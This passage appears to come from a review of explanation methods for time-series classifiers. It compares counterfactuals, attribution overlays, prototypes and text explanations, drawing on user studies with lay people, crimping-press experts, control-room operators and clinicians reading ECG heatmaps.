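The cost measures how far the new series is from the original, and f is the classifier's label. In the invented perturbation table for the twelve-point series, replacing points 3 to 6 lowered the probability of class A only to 0.52, so removing most of the hump isn't enough to change the label. A counterfactual might also deepen the dip at points 9 and 10. This would show how far the series is from the other class, which colour on the curve doesn't show. But another counterfactual might keep the hump and deepen the dip much further, so a single counterfactual can make the model's rule look simpler than it is.

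Counterfactuals have the advantage that anyone with access to the model can check them by running it on the changed series. Chukwu and colleagues did this for four methods, using up to 100 series from each of four datasets. On one heartbeat dataset, the model still gave the original label to 40 counterfactuals from AB-CF, 28 from Native Guide and 10 from each of the other two methods. No counterfactuals failed in this way on another heartbeat dataset. Software can discard the failed counterfactuals before a reader sees them, but then some predictions have no explanation.

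The counterfactuals that did work were highly sensitive to small random changes. This is a serious problem if a patient is supposed to act on one, which is the use Chukwu and colleagues are concerned with. It matters less if the counterfactual only describes the model, although a counterfactual whose label flips back with a little noise is a poor guide to what separates the classes.

Some counterfactual methods still rely on attribution. Native Guide finds a similar series from another class and copies part of it into the original. It chooses that part using class activation mapping, the attribution method on which Grad-CAM is based. If the attribution scores are wrong, Native Guide may change more of the signal than necessary, producing a valid counterfactual that misleads the reader about which parts matter.

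### Medical professionals who preferred marks

By contrast, the five medical professionals whom Beck and John surveyed chose the colour-coded map, which marked segments of a heartbeat from green for low relevance to red for high relevance. The counterfactual display had three curves: the measured heartbeat, a minimally changed version that the model would classify as normal, and an average heartbeat with the predicted arrhythmia.

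If the professionals had chosen at random, all five would have picked the map only about 3% of the time. The bigger problem is that the survey tested only one example of each display. Several respondents found the counterfactual display unclear because its arrhythmia didn't look realistic, so a more realistic one might have done better. One respondent pointed out that the display would become chaotic with several leads (the separate traces of a full heart recording). Twelve leads would need 36 curves, compared with 12 for the marked version.

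The result counts against showing counterfactuals to specialists first, but it doesn't contradict the advice to give them to lay people, because these respondents could read a heartbeat. A cardiologist who sees a mark on a familiar wave can often compare it with a normal heartbeat from memory, whereas a lay reader can't. The survey asked only about preference, so we don't know which display would have helped the professionals spot a wrong prediction.

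### Examples and counterfactuals tested in Bergen

In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues tested whether people could predict a classifier's output. Their 65 volunteers were informatics students and researchers, who were used to computers but not experts in the signals. Each curve covered 24 hours and showed electricity demand in Italian homes, the number of pedestrians on a street corner in Melbourne's Chinatown, or power use at a car-charging station. The classifiers labeled the curves as winter or summer, or as weekday or weekend.

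During training, one group saw six prototypes, which are real series chosen to represent many similar ones. Another group saw each prototype with a counterfactual from Native Guide. A third could also drag points on the curve and watch the predicted class and the counterfactual change. Everyone then predicted the classifier's label for ten new series from each dataset they completed, and could not go back to the prototypes.

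| Training display | Electricity demand | Pedestrians | Car charging | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Both, with editable points | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

Adding counterfactuals didn't help overall, but the results don't show that it did harm. If the paper's ± figures are standard deviations, the 4.3-point difference between the first two groups is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Most of the difference comes from the car-charging data, where the classifier was right only 57% of the time and its decisions may have had little to do with any pattern a person would recognise. On the other two datasets, the difference is about one point.

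Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that people who could edit the curves may have found exceptions to a useful rule of thumb and then abandoned it. These people also may not have explored the model very carefully, since they spent about 16 minutes in total on the task, hardly longer than the others. A later paper, *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025), proposes simplifying the curves shown to readers and evaluates this with computed metrics and language models that can read images.

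The counterfactuals looked a little like an overlay. The original curve was a solid line in the colour of its class, and dotted lines in the other class's colour appeared only where the counterfactual differed. Like an attribution mark, this directs attention to one stretch of the curve, but the distance between the lines shows how much the signal changed, not an importance score. All participants saw prototypes and none saw attribution marks, so we can't tell from the study how much prototypes helped or whether they are better than marks.

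Other studies also suggest that lay people can learn from examples of time series. In *INSIGHTS* (2026), 103 people tried to identify how a model behaved from a small set of demonstrations. They were right 77% of the time when the new method chose the demonstrations and 68% when an older one, ProtoDash, did. The difference between the methods was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Participants learned about the model's general behaviour, whereas an overlay explains one prediction.

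### Explanations in words

Text can accompany any of these displays. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) turned attribution scores into text in two ways. One method inserted the most influential measurements into a fixed template, and the other gave the important scores to a language model. The classifier recognised activities such as walking, sitting and lying down from motion-sensor recordings.

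Three experts in explainable AI and nine non-experts each judged explanations of 12 recordings. They saw the texts with plots of the signals and scores. The thesis illustrates such scores in a separate plot below the signals. Experts found text and plots together most helpful in 81% of their responses, and non-experts did in 68% of theirs. Non-experts chose text alone in 18% of their responses and plots alone in 10%.

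These percentages are less certain than they look because so few people took part. The non-experts' 108 responses came from only nine people, and the thesis's significance tests treat repeated answers from one person as independent. One of the three experts had trouble with the more complex plots because of colour blindness, which may explain some of the times that expert chose text.

Both groups preferred the language model's text to the template in about 78% of responses. The non-experts also rated it as more faithful, although the template copied its content directly from the scores and the language model could add false content. When Pourghasem gave the language model all the scores for an artificial series, it sometimes described near-zero values as important. Giving it only the influential points solved this. With real recordings, the model also described a high score as a strong acceleration,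 until Pourghasem instructed it not to infer movements from scores.

That instruction made the text more accurate but limited what it could explain. The text could identify which sensor and which moments mattered, as marks do, but not what the signal was doing there. The verbal rules from the previous section, which Martí-Pérez and colleagues tested, do describe patterns in the signal. For the twelve-point series, a text that names points 4 and 6 adds little to two red marks. It would add a lot to explain that the model responds to two raised shoulders, but that claim needs evidence beyond the scores.

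*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared types of explanation in a task without time series. Its 30 participants preferred language to feature-importance maps and performed better with it. However, they made fewer consecutive mistakes with decision trees than with language.

### Marks and counterfactuals in one interface

*Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that combines several of these forms. It starts with maps in which each dot is a whole time series and nearby dots have similar measurements, activations or attribution scores. Selecting a dot opens its curve with its attribution scores as background shading, the design that Schlegel and Keim criticised two years earlier.

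The user can drag points on the curve, smooth the change into its surroundings or replace a stretch with its average, and the software then reruns the classifier. If editing by hand is too tedious, Native Guide can generate a counterfactual. The user can also search for similar series and draw two curves on the same axes to compare them.

Two signal-processing engineers gave feedback during development, using recordings of engine noise. They first changed single high-scoring points, which had little effect. When they lowered a whole region around a high-scoring point, the prediction changed, and they began to suspect that lower values led to the "normal" class. The shading showed them where to start, and the edits let them test an idea about what mattered there. In a later example, the same kind of edit did not change the prediction of a more accurate network, so what they learned applied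 only to the first network.

This workflow is good for debugging but demanding to use. Schlegel and colleagues designed it for data scientists and domain experts and say it addresses end users only to a limited extent. In the Bergen study, people without such expertise showed no measurable benefit from editable curves. A simpler version for lay readers could show one marked curve and one checked counterfactual, without editing.

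A later tool, from Schlegel, Rauscher and Keim's *Interactive Counterfactual Generation for Univariate Time Series*, lets users drag a dot across the map to generate a new series. The colour of each line shows the predicted class, not attribution scores, so someone used to overlays could misread it. The abstract reports significant improvements in user understanding, but the paper contains only demonstrations by its authors and no user study.

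### Choosing a form by the reader's question

*Signal or noise?* points out that a mark on a heartbeat's T wave, produced as the heart muscle recovers, could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval (from the start of the main spike to the end of the T wave). A counterfactual with a lower T wave would suggest that height matters, and one with an earlier T wave would suggest that timing does. Similar heartbeats from the training data would show which known cases the model treats as alike, but they may share all three features.

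| Form | Question it answers | Possible explanation of the twelve-point series | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on the signal | Where did the model find its evidence? | Strong marks at points 4 and 6 | Guessing the wrong reason why those points mattered |
| Counterfactual | What change would alter the prediction? | The same series with a flatter hump and a deeper dip | Thinking that this is the only possible change |
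| Similar examples | Which known cases does the model treat as alike? | Other class A series with similar humps | Assuming that the most obvious shared feature was decisive |

Text can answer any of these questions, depending on what information the software puts into it.

Håvardstun and colleagues describe a case from Eviny, a Norwegian energy company, in which a system tells a homeowner that their electricity use is abnormal. Marks on the curve could show that the unusual part is between two and four in the morning, which might be enough to find a faulty appliance. A counterfactual could show how much lower the curve would have to be for the model to call it normal. Similar cases could help the homeowner judge whether the warning is plausible, but showing other customers' curves could reveal private information, a risk that Jeyakumar and colleagues raise about examples in general. A marked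 curve with a counterfactual drawn over the same hours seems most useful for the homeowner, though nobody has tested it against either display alone.

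## What engineers, operators and clinicians make of marked signals

Specialists know things about a signal that a homeowner doesn't. A process engineer knows how a bad joint changes a force curve, and a cardiologist knows which wave changes with which disease. They can therefore judge whether the marks make sense, but marks that make sense to them can still misrepresent what drove the model's prediction.

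### A band for the crimping press

Hofmann and colleagues designed their band overlay for people who run crimping machines. Conventional monitors compare each joint's force curve with a reference curve and raise an alarm when an area under the curve falls outside its tolerance. Operators can see which part of the curve was out of range, but someone has to set the tolerances by hand, and the monitors can miss subtle faults. A random forest needs no such tolerances but doesn't itself show where the problem lies, so the band is meant to show operators that.

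The researchers recorded 1,617 curves from two sizes of wire: 805 good joints, 515 with missing strands and 297 with trapped insulation. They trained the forest on 1,293 curves, and it classified 311 of the other 324 correctly (95.9%). Its 13 errors were six false alarms, four faults passed as good, and three mix-ups between the two faults.

For each curve, the software calculates a SHAP score for each of the 500 points and averages the scores over four phases of the press stroke. The tool first centres the terminal's flanks, then rolls them in around the wire, then compresses wire and terminal together. In the last phase, the finished joint springs back elastically as the tool begins to lift. The software normalises the four averages and draws them as colours on a pipe around the curve, with the predicted class above the plot. Operators therefore see one coloured stretch for each physical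 phase. As Hofmann and colleagues describe it, the display has no reference curve, so a strong colour on the compression phase doesn't show whether the force was too high or too low.

To check the scores, the researchers altered or removed every combination of one, two or three phases and trained 42 new forests on the results. Without the compression phase, accuracy fell to 86.1%, or 32 fewer correct curves out of 324. Changing any other single phase reduced the number of correct curves by only two to four. Compression was also the most useful phase by itself, with an accuracy of 90% to 92%.

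This supports the importance of compression, but compression is also the longest phase, with 39% of the points, and the researchers report overall accuracy instead of accuracy for each fault. Like other retraining tests, theirs shows more about what new models can learn from the data than about what the original model used. For example, springback has very low scores, yet a forest trained on springback alone was 78% to 80% accurate, compared with 50% for always answering "good".

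Two versions of the test also amount to one. Replacing a phase with zeros and replacing it with a random value gave identical accuracies in all 14 combinations. The random value was probably the same for every curve, and decision trees can't learn anything from a constant.

### Rolling in or compression

For missing strands, which phase ranks highest depends on whether the software averages the SHAP scores or adds them up. The table shows each phase's published mean score per point, the sum (the mean multiplied by the number of points) and the ratings from two process experts, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 3 (significant impact).

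| Phase | Points | Missing strands: mean | Sum | Experts | Trapped insulation: mean | Sum | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | 75 | 0.000828 | 0.062 | 0, 0 | 0.000400 | 0.030 | 0, 0 |
| Rolling in | 75 | 0.001959 | 0.147 | 0, 1 | 0.000903 | 0.068 | 3, 2 |
| Compression | 195 | 0.001677 | 0.327 | 3, 3 | 0.002709 | 0.528 | 3, 1 |
| Springback | 155 | 0.000269 | 0.042 | 0, 0 | 0.000420 | 0.065 | 0, 0 |

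For missing strands, rolling in has the highest mean contribution, although one expert gave it 0 and the other gave it 1. Compression's summed contribution is more than twice that of rolling in, which agrees with both experts. The band's colours show the mean, which correctly reflects that the evidence is more concentrated in the rolling-in phase, but an operator who wants to know which phase contributed most to the decision needs the sum.

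The sums can also be used to check the published numbers. SHAP scores add up to the model's output minus the base value, and a forest's output is normally a probability. The base value for missing strands should be close to that class's share of the data, 32%. The four sums add up to 0.58, so the forest gave these joints an average probability of about 90%, which is plausible for such an accurate classifier. However, the paper also lists separate means for joints with one, two and three missing strands, and the sums for two missing strands add up to 1.00. This would make the average probability 132%, so those means must contain an error or use a different scale.

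For trapped insulation, summing makes the agreement with the experts worse. The experts rated rolling in higher than compression (5 points in total against 4), but compression's mean is 3 times that of rolling in, and its sum is almost 8 times as high. The sum for rolling in is barely above that for springback, which both experts rated 0.

### What the two experts judged

Hofmann and colleagues showed experts a force curve labelled with a fault and asked which phase "most clearly indicates this quality class" and what happens physically. The researchers then compared the answers with two pictures from their system to test whether the model's scores agree with engineering knowledge. The experts never rated the band and no operators took part, so the study doesn't test whether an operator can read it.

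Agreement is good for missing strands. The picture colours compression most strongly, rolling-in moderately and springback faintly. That order differs from the class means, presumably because the system draws one curve at a time and this curve wasn't typical. A different example could have had the strongest colour on rolling-in.

For trapped insulation, the picture highlights compression, then springback and, faintly, centring. Both experts had rated springback and centring 0, and the description of the picture doesn't list rolling in among the highlighted phases. Hofmann and colleagues still find overall agreement. They explain that the effect can move between rolling in and compression, depending on the insulation's thickness. This is fair, especially since the software puts the boundary at point 150 on every curve. They also suggest that the model may have found dependencies that the experts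 missed. That may be true, but if a match confirms the display and a mismatch shows extra insight, no expert rating could have counted against it.

The model may also rely on the same phase as the experts for a different reason. The experts chose compression for missing strands because squeezing fewer strands takes less force. But Hofmann and colleagues rescale the curves to a fixed range before passing them to the forest. If they scaled each curve by its own peak, every curve would have the same maximum, and the forest couldn't use the low peak force. It would have to rely on the shape of the compression phase. The band would look the same in either case, and an engineer would probably assume it reflected the lower force.

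A more useful test would show operators the band along with some of the forest's mistakes. If the band helps them recognise the six false alarms without making them reject correct warnings, it is useful on the factory floor, even if they disagree with its colours.

### Control rooms without marks on the curve

The 14 control room operators in the study by Brorsson and colleagues did use a working display, but it had no overlay. Its four views showed:

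- a graph of the forecast with the sensor data
- how often the key process value would fall within each of several intervals
- the weight of each sensor in the model
- the curves of all sensors for any period the operator selected

To connect a sensor's weight with its behaviour, operators had to look at two separate views.

They used the weights as a guide to which sensor curves to examine. The model also provided attention weights for particular sensors at particular moments, but Brorsson and colleagues found these mostly redundant. This is discouraging for overlays, because their contribution is to show the timing of the evidence. Timing may matter less in these plants than in crimping, though, because pulp and ore processing respond slowly to adjustments and the operator mainly needs to know which quantity is causing trouble. Crimping has only one curve, and the phase is a clue to the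 physical cause.

All eight mining operators had trouble finding the information they needed to predict the hidden forecast. Follow-up questions showed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally check, a problem that a band or coloured line can't fix. Operators who knew less about AI were also unsure what the sensor weights meant, and a coloured curve without an explanation might well cause the same confusion.

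The four operators who relied on the explanations to predict the forecast were split evenly between the two sites. The paper's group sizes are inconsistent, however, as it describes six pulp and eight mining operators but counts the strategies of seven pulp and six mining operators. Brorsson and colleagues suggest improving the test by balancing the number of correct and incorrect forecasts among those hidden. An operator who ignores the explanations and predicts the process from experience would then fail to predict the model's incorrect forecasts.

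Baer and colleagues used an invented signal in their lay study so that participants would have no prior knowledge of it, but operators already have a good idea where their process is heading. They need an explanation to help them decide whether to trust a particular forecast and which setting to change. Neither preference votes nor ordinary forward simulation measures whether it does.

### Doctors and heatmaps of the heart

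Doctors have judged marked signals more often than engineers have, mostly as heatmaps. In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* (Storås, Mæland and colleagues, 2025), medical experts assessed nine attribution methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, applied to a network that predicted intervals and amplitudes from ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The researchers also ran a perturbation test, and its results differed considerably from the experts' judgements. No method was consistently the best, though some were clearly worse.

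The experts had firm expectations about where the marks should fall, because the height of a wave is visible at that wave and an interval runs between two points that a cardiologist can find. But the QT interval usually gets shorter when the heart beats faster, so a network could estimate it partly from the spacing of the beats. Faithful marks would then fall outside the interval and look wrong to a cardiologist. The disagreement between the experts and the perturbation tests doesn't show that this happened, since those tests have faults too, but it does show that an expert's approval can't replace a test of the scores.

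Storås and colleagues recommend trying several attribution methods to find the most suitable one. This could backfire if doctors choose the picture they like best, because they would tend to choose the one that looks most like a textbook example, regardless of how the network made its prediction. Drawing the same scores on the curve wouldn't prevent this bias.

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) asked three clinicians to review 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The clinicians first judged the likelihood that a blocked artery was causing a heart attack, then saw a saliency map of the network's evidence. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the maps 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness. Their confidence in the network's predictions was higher, at 1.71, so it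 probably came from something other than the maps.

The maps often emphasised two of the twelve leads, I and aVL, even when other leads had obvious changes in the ST segment. Riek and colleagues think this happens because the network mixes information across leads in its early calculations. A clinician might conclude from such a map that the network didn't use those changes, when it may have used them in a form that the map couldn't trace to the right lead.

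Heatmaps can also reduce trust. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023), two physicians examined Grad-CAM heatmaps with the ECG drawn on top. The network predicted the patient's sex, which doctors can't normally tell from an ECG, so the physicians had no established criteria to check the marks against. They still expected to see the same part of every heartbeat marked, but they found no waveform that consistently matched the marked areas, and their confidence in the network fell.

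Their loss of confidence may have been reasonable, because the network was right only 74% of the time on the test set and Grad-CAM produces coarse maps that can spread the evidence over several beats. The physicians also asked for the predicted probabilities and for information about the training data. An overlay provides neither, but both are easy to print beside it.

*Signal or noise?* defines six levels of explanation for ECG models, which help describe what these doctors were missing. They run from 0 (a bare prediction) to 5 (an explanation like an expert's). Heatmaps reach level 1, because they show only where the evidence is. Level 2 shows how changing the ECG would change the prediction, level 3 names the clinical feature, and level 4 gives the reason it supports the diagnosis. A coloured line or band is also level 1, however well it is drawn. Doctors also combine features across leads.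 For example, a raised ST segment in leads V2 and V3 can be harmless by itself but suggest a blocked blood supply if other leads show matching changes. Marking each lead separately doesn't show whether the model combined these changes.

This may be why the maps seem to change so little in practice. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, finds that clinicians often treat them as reassurance after the fact and seldom change a patient's treatment because of them. The five medical professionals in Beck and John's study preferred a coloured map to a counterfactual display, but clinicians can prefer a display without it affecting their decisions.

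### Marks that match expectations

Researchers call an explanation plausible when it agrees with what an expert would mark. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), for instance, counts a heatmap as plausible if it matches the areas a radiologist considers relevant. Plausibility matters because a model that relies on sensible evidence is more likely to work on new data. But an expert can only compare the marks with the signal, not with the model's calculations. In a controlled test with a misleading shortcut, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training methods that made explanations more plausible didn't improve their faithfulness to those calculations as consistently. It concluded that neither quality can be inferred from the other.

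*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) created counterfactual ECGs by replacing parts of abnormal ECGs with parts of real normal ones until the classifier changed its prediction to "normal". It then drew the altered trace in red over the original in black. In a questionnaire, medical experts rated these plots 3.69 out of 5 on average. Ratings were lowest for sinus bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, at 3.11.

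In two of the bradycardia examples that most experts rated as misleading, the altered trace still had a heart rate of about 50 beats per minute, which is too slow to count as normal. These examples therefore fail to illustrate the disease. But if the classifier did label the altered trace normal, as the method intends, they show that it doesn't depend on heart rate in the way a doctor would. Li and colleagues had asked how far each explanation made the diagnostic criteria more apparent. Explanations that agree with medicine score better on that question, so the experts who rated these examples as misleading answered it correctly.

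*Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning* (2018) colours force curves from people's footsteps according to their LRP scores. The paper relates the marked parts to known features of walking and concludes that such models are applicable in clinical gait analysis. A later study, *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis* (2019), calculated scores for each recording's true class instead of the class the model predicted, then averaged them. This is a reasonable way to study what a model has learned about a disorder, but when the model is wrong, the scores show the evidence for the right answer, so a clinician can't see what caused the mistake.

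*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that domain experts confirmed the method's practical use on blast furnace data because the causes it identified matched known process failures. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking plot, since the goal is to find the cause of a real failure, but it doesn't show how the method performs when the cause is unfamiliar.

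Explanations may also make people less critical when they already agree with the model. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a study without time series displays, professionals decided faster when the model agreed with their first judgement, and faster still when it also gave an explanation. When the model disagreed, an explanation made them think for longer. The extra speed may have come partly from practice, because the cases with explanations were always the last five of ten. If the effect is real, a band that highlights the expected phase would discourage experts from looking again when they and the model have made the same mistake.

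According to *ECG-XPLAIM*, a review of explainable AI in cardiology by Salih and colleagues found that only 11% of studies involved clinicians in judging the explanations, and 43% didn't assess the explanations' quality.

Crimping would be a good setting for measuring how much experts rely on what they expect to see. Researchers could add a small artificial bump to the springback phase of every faulty training curve, train a forest on the altered data and use a perturbation test to confirm that its predictions depend on the bump. They would show one group of process experts a band that correctly marks springback and another group a band that wrongly marks compression. They would then ask both groups whether they trust the forest and whether it will still detect faulty joints that have no bump. If the experts shown the wrong band trust the forest more and fail to predict the missed faults,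 their approval comes from their expectations.
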